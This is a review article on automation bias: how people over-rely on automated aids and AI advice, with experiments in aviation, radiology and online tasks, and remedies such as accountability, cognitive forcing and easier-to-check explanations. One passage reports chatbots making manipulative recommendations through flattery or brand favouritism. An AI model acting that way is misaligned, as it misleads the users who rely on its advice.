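# Reducing automation bias: accountability, cognitive forcing, training and confidence displays

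## What automation bias is and how experiments measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. The aid can be a cockpit warning system, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, or a language model that suggests a diagnosis. People adopt such aids because they are usually right, but a person who has stopped looking at other information cannot notice when the aid fails. Psychologists first described the effect in aviation, and later researchers found it in medicine and office work. Experimenters have tried to reduce it by making people accountable, making them think before they accept advice, training them, and displaying how reliable the advice is.

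The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice despite the availability of better evidence, which they either did not check or discounted. Verification, or checking the aid's output against independent information before acting on it, guards against commission errors. Omission errors are harder to guard against because the person has to keep watching even when the aid has not reported a problem.

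### The W/PANES experiment

An experiment from the 1990s shows both errors in a simple form. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes 80 undergraduates flying a simulated flight on a NASA program called W/PANES. The screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target, which took the most constant attention. In another, the aircraft moved across a map, and the student pressed a red or blue button each time it passed a marker of that colour, as if radioing in a position. A third part held gauges. The student pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone, or a reset button when three went red together. If the student did nothing, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds.

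The fourth part was for the aid. For half of the students, it displayed messages announcing each event and what to do. The other half did the same tasks without messages. Everyone completed eight trials of just over eight minutes each, with 100 events in all.

Skitka planned 12 failures of the aid. It gave no message for six events, and for six others it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students with the aid that it was not fully reliable and that their other instruments were always accurate, so the students should have followed the instruments whenever the two conflicted.

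Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The scoring was lenient, because any response to an event, even a wrong one, counted as noticing it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one of them followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

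Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other group on the 88 events the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 planned failures. Their total was close to the 88 a person would score by always following the aid and doing nothing else.

The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed on average that it had announced about 81%. They relied on it even though they thought it missed more events than it did, so ignorance of its faults does not explain these results.

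### Three proposed causes

One explanation is that people save effort, since accepting a message takes almost no attention compared with checking a gauge. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) connect the bias to a general tendency to save mental effort. They also cite earlier reviews reporting that people are more likely to trust an aid too much when its output is harder to verify. If saving effort is the main cause, the remedy is to make people do some of the thinking before they can accept the advice.

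People may also believe that the aid is better at the task than they are, so deferring to it feels like good judgement. The natural remedy in that case is to tell them accurately, through training or on the display, how often the aid is right.

The third proposed cause is diffusion of responsibility. People working in groups often put in less effort than they do alone, and a person may treat an automated aid as another crew member whose job is to watch the gauges. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's performance or decisions to someone else, would make the person responsible for watching them again.

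Skitka's questionnaire gives some support to the last two. Students who said that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them off-load responsibility, committed more errors of both kinds, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.66. However, these figures come from 39 students who answered after the session, and a student who had simply followed the messages might well describe that as off-loading. The experiment does not separate the causes, and more than one may operate at once.

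It is also unclear how far the second cause is specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. Part of what researchers call automation bias may be how people ordinarily take advice when they are unsure.

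### Is it a mistake to check rarely?

Neville Moray, a human-factors researcher, objected to the assumption that a missed failure reveals a fault in the operator. Someone with several tasks cannot watch every instrument all the time. If an aid almost never fails, it may be rational to check it rarely, even though this means occasionally missing a failure. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in 2000 about "complacency", a closely related term for watching automation too little. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as writing that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

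Suppose a check takes k in time and attention, the aid fails in a share q of cases, and an uncaught failure does L in harm, measured on the same scale as k. If a check always exposes a failure, it is worth making only when q × L is greater than k. As the aid improves, q shrinks, and at some point the effort of checking every case outweighs the harm it prevents.

Researchers who accept this point can still test for bias by working out how often a person should check, given the costs, and comparing that with how often people do check. Only checking less often than the optimal rate counts as a bias. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this approach to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Under the model's cost function, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier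 data, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored in a more costly way. This counts against Moray's defence for this one task, though the result depends on the costs the modellers assigned.

Skitka did not calculate an optimal rate for W/PANES. The students with the aid had a higher total score, which fits Moray's view, since relying on the aid clearly benefited them. But if they had been shifting their attention to where it was more useful, their joystick tracking should have been better than the other group's, and it was not significantly better. They also reported just as much effort, and they needed only to look at a gauge or a map on the same screen to see that a directive was wrong. It seems likely that many of the 3.92 commission errors were real mistakes. The evidence is weaker for the omissions, which only continuous watching would have prevented.

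### AI systems and expert users

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and little relevant skill, so it matters whether professionals show the effect too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

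Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got fewer than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion right. That group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

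These numbers do not estimate the harm in a real clinic. As Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The figures also compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, rather than to unaided readings, so the gap includes the help the right suggestions gave.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared reading with AI to unaided reading. Ten readers from the British breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. These specialists, using a real product, made the same omission error as the W/PANES students.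 On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers did better with the AI than without it, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21%. The study was small, and the researchers had filled the test set with cases that the AI got wrong.

Expertise seems to protect people from automation bias in some tasks but not in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with nine readers, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but did not change the ratings of very experienced readers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found evidence of automation bias and four that did not. In those four, experts worked on tasks from their own field.

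In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 ordinary online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had prepared by hand, and the worker marked it correct or incorrect. Workers with a more favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite the experiment as evidence that automation bias persists with new AI tools.

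Workers in the study also accepted some errors for reasons other than a failure to check. They caught 82% of figures with a misspelt or invented value, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules for what counts as an emission. Many workers may have checked these figures carefully and still not known they were wrong.

### Why right advice matters as well as wrong

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These workers accepted more of the wrong figures, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a regression with controls. Measuring only the responses to wrong figures would have made the typing requirement look harmful.

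Researchers therefore need two measures. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject. For a choice between two options, where rejecting wrong advice means choosing correctly, the two combine as follows:

accuracy = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

Here p is how often the aid is right, c is the share of right advice that people follow, and w is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Over-reliance is w, and under-reliance is 1 − c.

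Take an invented aid that is right 90% of the time, and a remedy that cuts w from 0.60 to 0.40. That is a large improvement on wrong advice. Suppose the remedy also makes people slightly more suspicious in general, so that c slips from 0.95 to 0.92. Over 1,000 decisions the result is:

| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the aid is right (900 cases) | 855 | 828 |
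| Correct when the aid is wrong (100 cases) | 40 | 60 |
| Overall accuracy | 89.5% | 88.8% |

The remedy prevents 20 errors and causes 27. When p is 0.9, right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, so accuracy rises only if w falls by more than nine times as much as c.

Accuracy is not always the right measure. It counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as one error each, but a hospital might accept several unnecessary recalls to avoid one missed cancer. When there are more than two options, the formula also overstates people's accuracy, because someone who rejects a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong answer.

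The formula also shows that a remedy's effect depends on the share of errors that researchers plant. With an aid that is right only 70% of the time, as in the 40 test mammograms of Dratsch and colleagues, the same invented remedy would raise accuracy from 78.5% to 82.4%. It would lower accuracy if the aid were right more than about 87% of the time. A remedy can thus improve decisions in an experiment with many planted errors and make them worse in everyday use, where the aid is more reliable.

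## Making people accountable for their decisions

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look for its weak points before someone else does. Accepting an automated aid's output without checking it is an obvious weak point, so expecting an interview about the decision should lead them to verify the output first. Accountability mainly targets one proposed cause of automation bias, diffusion of responsibility.

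*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis by Wilkins (2019), describes earlier experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that support this mechanism. Accountable participants gave less weight to whatever they learned first, and took more account of a person's situation when explaining that person's behaviour. Wilkins also distinguishes responsibility, an obligation to do something, from accountability, which is being ready to explain what one did. A pilot can be responsible for watching the gauges without expecting anyone to ask about them.

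A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins cites, found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before they decided. Someone who hears about the interview afterwards can only defend a choice they have already made.

### What people have to answer for

The researchers who ran the W/PANES flight simulations began testing this remedy in the 1990s. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported studies of it in two groups of participants. The fullest test is in *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). The researchers had 181 non-pilots fly the simulation with its imperfect aid. They told one group that nobody was recording their performance. Everyone else expected an interview afterwards in which, depending on their group, they would have to justify their overall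 performance, accuracy, response speed or joystick tracking.

Participants who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than the non-accountable group and verified the aid's messages more often. Those accountable for speed or tracking did not make fewer errors, and they checked even less than the people who believed nobody was recording them.

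The effect therefore depends on what people have to answer for. Looking at a gauge delays a response and takes attention away from the joystick, so people who must explain only their speed or tracking have a reason not to look. By the same logic, a manager who asks staff to account for the number of cases they clear each day would encourage them to accept the aid's output without checking it.

Working with someone else does not seem to have the same effect on its own. In a later W/PANES experiment, Skitka compared people flying alone with two-person crews. The crews made about as many errors of both kinds as the people flying alone. Both crew members had been told they were responsible for monitoring events, but neither expected to have to justify how they had done it.

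The 2000 experiment has a weak comparison group. Volunteers usually assume that someone will look at their results, and people who are told that nobody is recording them may try less hard than usual. Some of the apparent benefit of accountability could therefore come from reduced effort in the comparison group. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the participants accountable for speed and tracking also expected an interview, and their errors did not fall.

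### Accountability or a clear goal?

The participants may have been responding to a goal rather than to the prospect of justifying themselves. Telling people that an interview will be about accuracy also tells them to aim for accuracy, and research on goal setting has found that people work harder towards a specific goal than when they are asked to do their best. This would explain why each group's behaviour followed the subject of its interview. The experiment could not rule out this explanation, because no group received a goal without an interview.

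The results for overall performance count somewhat against this explanation, because that goal also reduced errors even though it was hardly more specific than a request to do well. A direct test would need a group told to be accurate but with no interview planned. The answer matters in practice because an instruction costs much less than an interview.

Financial pressure can also improve how people use advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), participants used an AI system's advice to detect fake reviews, and the experimenters raised the stakes by drawing on people's dislike of losing money. Participants with more at stake rejected wrong advice more often. This suggests that people may check more because they care more about the result, even when they do not have to explain it to anyone. But the bonus in the emissions-checking experiment by Beck and colleagues did not help. It offered a possible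 gain rather than threatening a loss, which may partly explain the different results.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Professional pilots responded differently from the volunteers in the 2000 experiment. For *Automation Bias*, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of most dials, to fly simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance.

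They then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Pilots who reported a strong sense of accountability checked the automation against other information more often and made fewer errors. This comparison does not show that the feeling caused the checking, because the researchers could not assign it at random as they could the accountability conditions. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case airlines would not increase checking by making other pilots feel accountable. Pilots who had checked carefully could also have described themselves as accountable for that reason. And because the researchers made this comparison after the main analysis, the pattern is more likely to have arisen by chance.

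The lack of effect from imposed accountability is also hard to interpret. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and to regulators, so an experimenter's request for justification may add little to the accountability they feel. If so, imposing accountability may work best on people who have none to begin with, and people who operate dangerous equipment usually have some.

### Tests with other tasks

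A later experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), also varied the aid's reliability. In a simulated combat task, 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Overall, students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. They may have stopped following the aid's mistakes, or they may simply have searched the screen more carefully, since people also misidentify targets on their own. Few organisations would adopt an aid that is wrong four times in ten, and errors are easier to notice when they are that common.

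Wilkins asked whether accountability still works when no authority figure is in the room, as would often be the case at work. In the experiment, each participant treated patients in a simulated hospital while a computer agent ran a second one. Participants could lend the agent doctors, nurses and surgeons, and the agent lent staff back about as generously as they did. Wilkins analysed data from 40 participants. Half had read in their training slides that an expert would interview them about their strategies. The other half had been told that a faulty hard drive had prevented data collection, and an unplugged drive lay beside the computer to make this believable.

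The accountable participants lent an average of 13.9 staff, compared with 9.25 in the other group. As a result, the agent's hospital treated more patients (57.95 against 53.2), and the participants' own hospitals treated fewer (79.6 against 82.6). The combined totals did not differ significantly. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), which appears to report the same experiment, adds that accountable participants took longer to decide.

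The agent gave no advice, so the experiment did not test automation bias. It shows that a single line about an interview can change how people work with a machine, even without a supervisor present. Accountable participants divided their effort between the two hospitals differently, but the system as a whole treated no more patients. Both groups could see the scores as they played, which may have motivated the non-accountable group as well.

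### A reminder of legal responsibility

Organisations often try to make staff accountable with a notice telling them that the final decision is theirs. Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested such a notice in a simulated hiring task with 93 participants, most of them psychology students. An AI dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants chose the best five for each. Each set of ratings contained three deliberate errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement, and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

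All participants read a description of the dashboard. One group also read that they were responsible for the selection and that they had to verify the ratings, because EU data-protection law gives applicants the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. This group expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Another group instead read a warning that such systems can make errors.

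The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on the time participants spent, the number of times they clicked, or the number of pages they opened. In the first task, participants who received the reminder opened an average of 10.47 detailed pages, compared with 8.32 for those who read only the description. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about four fewer pages to eight more, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The reminder also did not significantly improve the choice of applicants, but there was little room for improvement because every group picked more than four of the five best applicants on average. The warning about errors increased checking on some measures but did not lead to better choices.

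Participants who had read the reminder agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, with an average rating of 3.50 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 in the group given only the description. But the computer's records show no significant difference in how much the two groups checked. An organisation that asked its staff whether such a notice had made them more careful could therefore get a misleading answer.

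Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which draws on earlier research, is that people perform better when they must answer for how they reach a decision than when they must answer for its outcome. This fits only partly, because the reminder made participants responsible for the selection but also told them to expect questions about their reasoning. The second is that participants in any experiment expect someone to evaluate them, a problem that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had also noted. The people who read only the description may therefore already have felt accountable. The comparison group in the 2000 experiment was told that nobody was recording their performance, but these participants were not. This could explain much of the difference between the two results, and it suggests that making people accountable has less effect when they already believe someone is watching.

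### When following the aid is easier to defend

People who are held accountable want a decision they can justify, which may not be the one most likely to be right. In one of the experiments Wilkins describes, Tetlock told participants they would have to justify their views to someone who disagreed. Participants either thought about the issue in a more complex way or shifted their views. If the people judging a decision trust the automated system, following its advice may be the easiest way to satisfy them.

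Suppose a person has two options and thinks that the aid's advice is wrong with probability r. Let F be the blame for following wrong advice, and D the blame for departing from right advice. Departing from the advice carries less expected blame only if

r × F > (1 − r) × D, or equivalently r > D / (D + F)

If following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice bring equal blame, the person should reject the advice whenever they think it is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting correct advice brings three times as much blame, they need to be more than 75% sure that the aid is wrong. When they are between 50% and 75% sure, they protect themselves by following advice they believe is probably wrong, so making them more accountable would increase over-reliance.

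An experiment on property values gives some evidence that people behave in this way. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023), 410 online workers were asked to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, and others had to report it on a loan application that a lender would review. After giving their first estimate, they received another from either an algorithm or an estate agent, always 6% lower than their own, and could then revise theirs.

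The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their initial figure toward the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at $300,000, receives advice of $282,000 and settles on $291,000 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. When participants saw no information about the adviser's accuracy, the algorithm's advice had an average weight of 0.72 for the loan application and 0.53 for the decision to sell.

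The extra reliance among people reporting to a lender was specific to the algorithm, so it wasn't simply caution in response to advice that always pointed to a lower value. The estate agent's advice was just as low, but without accuracy information people gave it a weight of only 0.58 for the loan application. The averages that Aghazadeh and colleagues report imply a similar weight for the decision to sell.

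People who report to others may value an algorithm because it looks objective. In a follow-up experiment, 101 workers chose an adviser for the loan application. When instructed to seek an objective estimate, 54% preferred the algorithm, compared with only 37% when instructed to seek an accurate one. On average, participants thought humans were more prone to bias but algorithms slightly more prone to error, so some may have chosen the algorithm for how it would look to others. The evidence is weak because the difference between 54% and 37% could plausibly be due to chance.

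The researchers also had not predicted the main result, and the two situations differed in more than accountability. Participants with the loan application reported only slightly more concern about justifying their use of the advice (3.82 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale). The gap in reliance nearly closed (0.70 against 0.65) when participants learned that 90% of the algorithm's estimates were accurate. The experiment measured how far people moved towards the advice but did not compare their estimates to a true value, so the extra reliance may have been justified.

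*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is a registered forecasting experiment in which participants predict demand for a product with or without an AI tool. The researchers separately vary trust in the tool and accountability for its errors. The trial began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027.

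## Making people think before they accept advice

Accountability gives people a reason to check an aid's advice but leaves the checking to them. A cognitive forcing function is a step in the task that makes the user think before accepting advice, such as having to decide before seeing the advice. The step has to require the user to do something. In one flight simulation, the on-screen word "Verify" required no action and had no effect.

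The idea comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic and relies on rules of thumb, and System 2, which is slow and takes effort. People use System 1 for most decisions because it usually works. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used this theory to argue that people rarely assess each AI recommendation separately, and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. This would explain why showing people the AI's reasons often fails to reduce over-reliance. Someone who barely reads an explanation may still take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

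Forcing functions were first used in medicine, where many diagnostic errors come from putting information together badly rather than from lack of knowledge. The physician Pat Croskerry wrote about forcing strategies for clinical decisions in 2003. Medical schools can warn doctors about common biases in advance, but a forcing function interrupts the decision itself, for example with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out", or a requirement to rule out an alternative diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such interruptions improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching did.

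### The meal-planning experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions with AI advice by analysing the decisions of 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They picked the ingredient to remove from one list of about ten and its replacement from another.

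The researchers simulated an AI that identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates. Participants could catch this mistake by comparing the photograph with the AI's list of ingredients.

Some participants worked without AI. In two other conditions, the advice appeared immediately with an explanation. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for its top four replacements. One of the two conditions also showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain.

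The three forcing designs gave the same advice and explanation but changed how people reached them. In the "on demand" design, participants saw only the meal until they clicked a button to ask for the AI's suggestion. The researchers expected people to engage more with advice they had requested.

In the "update" design, participants made both choices unaided, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. If the AI disagreed with them, they might be curious why.

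In the "wait" design, a message that the AI was processing the image stayed on the screen for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. This gave participants time to form their own hypothesis and then check whether the explanation supported it.

Each participant worked under two conditions, with 12 scored meals in each. The AI's suggestion was wrong for three of the 12. The results, averaged over the designs of each type, were:

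| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% when participants chose what to remove. But participants with forcing still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. For the complete decision, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

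Forcing did not significantly change accuracy across all meals, which suggests that it did some harm when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues did not report separate scores for right advice, but these can be estimated from their averages. Without forcing, 56% of answers were right overall and 8% were right when the AI was wrong, so about 72% were right when the AI was right. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives about 67%. This estimated five-point loss nearly cancelled out the 19-point gain when the AI was wrong, because the AI was right more often than not. By the accuracy formula given earlier, the same changes would lower accuracy by two to three points if the AI were right 90% of the time. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) also describes the experiment as showing that forcing reduced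 reliance on correct advice.

The main comparison pooled the three forcing designs, so it supports forcing in general more than any one design. Differences among the three were not significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a large one, because only about 44 people used each design and each person saw just three wrong suggestions with it. The experiment does not show that a 30-second wait works as well as deciding first, or that either would work without an explanation.

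The designs may also work for different reasons. The on-demand design could reduce over-reliance without making anyone think harder, because people who never click the button cannot follow the advice. In the update design, participants began without AI. People without AI removed the right ingredient in 49% of the meals the AI got wrong, so if participants in the update design finished near the pooled figure of 27%, many must have abandoned a correct answer after seeing wrong advice.

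Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate explanations (an average of 2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust in the AI and willingness to use the system were slightly but not significantly lower with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people like the most effective designs least. Their main evidence is that participants who trusted or liked a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. This correlation could arise because people who are inclined to trust AI both rate it highly and follow its wrong advice.

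### Who benefits from forcing

A forcing function may do little for people who dislike the thinking it demands. Buçinca and colleagues therefore used four questions to measure participants' need for cognition, or how much they enjoy and seek effortful thinking, and split them at the median score. In the higher-scoring half, forcing reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57% when participants chose what to remove. In the lower-scoring half, the drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant. The high scorers were already better at the task, so the researchers warned that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

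The evidence for this is weak, because a significant effect in one half of the participants and a non-significant effect in the other does not show that the effects differ. When the AI was wrong, the share of participants who removed the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The difference in improvement was clearer for the complete decision, where high scorers rose from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to 6%.

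People with a high need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate explanations, while those with a low need rated the two about equally. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people with a low need for cognition might therefore benefit from stricter forcing and still accept it.

In a later, less encouraging study, Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing interventions with 373 participants who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, none of the interventions reduced the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, and they were especially ineffective among people with a low need for cognition. Thinking for longer may not help people whose own assumptions agree with a biased recommendation.

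### Partial explanations, plans and warnings

An interface can also make people think by giving a partial explanation, which shows some of the AI's solution and leaves the user to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 264 and 210 participants. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of the results, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete explanations reduced it more. Withholding steps may have encouraged people to think, but it also gave them less to check the answer against.

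Newer AI tools often present a plan before starting a longer piece of work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions about such plans with 214 participants doing AI-assisted writing tasks. Before reviewing the AI's draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind its plan. Another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

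The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the what-if question brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. All of the forcing groups had to stop and think, so the difference between them suggests that what people think about matters as well as the interruption. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the less effective one.

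Forcing may also add little to a well-timed warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built software that monitors a chatbot conversation and warns the user about manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. They tested it on 150 people in five groups. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish whether writing weakened the warnings, but it provides no evidence that writing helped.

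### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Perhaps the simplest forcing function to add to a professional's work is having them decide before they see the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes a 2026 experiment in which nearly 800 participants, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. Both laypeople and physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

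Deferring more is harmful only when the advice is wrong. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instead measured the quality of the whole diagnosis. They gave 70 clinicians up to six written cases and an AI system based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the system could also compare the clinician's reasoning with its own.

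Clinicians who decided before seeing the AI's analysis scored an average of 75% at first and 82% after seeing it. Those who saw it first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. The group that saw the analysis first did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

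These results are compatible with the Columbia experiment. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so a clinician who deferred to it would usually have improved. The trial did not plant wrong advice and could not show whether deciding first helped clinicians resist the AI's errors. Even this strong system's advice sometimes did harm. Among clinicians who decided first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI but fell in 12.

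In the trial, clinicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and those answers seem to have influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The clinician's answers sometimes influenced the model even though it was instructed to disregard them. To get an independent second opinion, a hospital would need software that withholds the clinician's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

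### Making advice cheaper to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain over-reliance differently. They argue that people decide, often unconsciously, whether checking advice is worth the effort. They suggest that in the meal task, using the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people had little reason to use it. If so, making checking easier would reduce over-reliance.

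Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, using mazes with four possible exits. In most of the studies, a simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

The earlier rule, that a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than q × L (the chance of an error times the loss it causes), helps to explain their prediction. Without an explanation, checking means solving the maze, which takes effort s. With a drawn route, it means following the line and looking for a crossed wall, which takes effort e. The explanation should change a person's behaviour only if

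e < q × L < s

If the maze is easy enough that s is below q × L, people will check without an explanation. If e is above q × L, they will accept the suggestion even with an explanation.

The results mostly fit. The drawn route reduced over-reliance in large mazes but made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. A written list of directions ("left, up, right"), which is much harder to follow, was no better than no explanation. In an exploratory test where the route turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

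Raising L by paying participants 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance. Beck and colleagues' bonus may have failed because it did not reward each correct answer, so carefully checking any one figure might have earned nothing. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to use or that came with harder mazes.

This account can also explain why forcing works. With a 30-second wait, accepting the advice is no longer the quick option. People who decide first have already worked through the problem, so comparing their answer with the AI's takes little extra effort. The two accounts may describe the same behaviour, but they imply different remedies. The maze studies did not include a forcing function, and the meal experiment did not include an explanation that was much easier to check than the task was to do,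 so neither compared the remedies directly. The advantage of complete over partial explanations is some evidence for making checks easier.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case, however, because the route contains everything needed to check the answer and the simulated AI always revealed its mistake. An explanation protects people only if it makes the error easier to see than it would be from the problem alone, and a language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. In the Columbia experiment, a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

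### Is the interruption all that matters?

In a 2022 blog post, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman wrote that research on forcing functions had disappointed her. Her first reaction was to ask whether "all you have to do is interrupt people" to improve their decisions. If so, researchers had been wrong to assume that people were choosing deliberately. She also worried that a simple lesson about stopping to think hides the different reasons people have for being careless. In her view, the harder problems involve people who reason deliberately but start from mistaken beliefs.

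Part of Hullman's own answer was that a pause may improve decisions more than many sophisticated alternatives, and that it is better for researchers to credit the interruption than a new kind of explanation that happened to come with it. A commenter on the post added that interrupting oneself is harder than it sounds, and recalled driving to work for 45 minutes without paying attention to anything.

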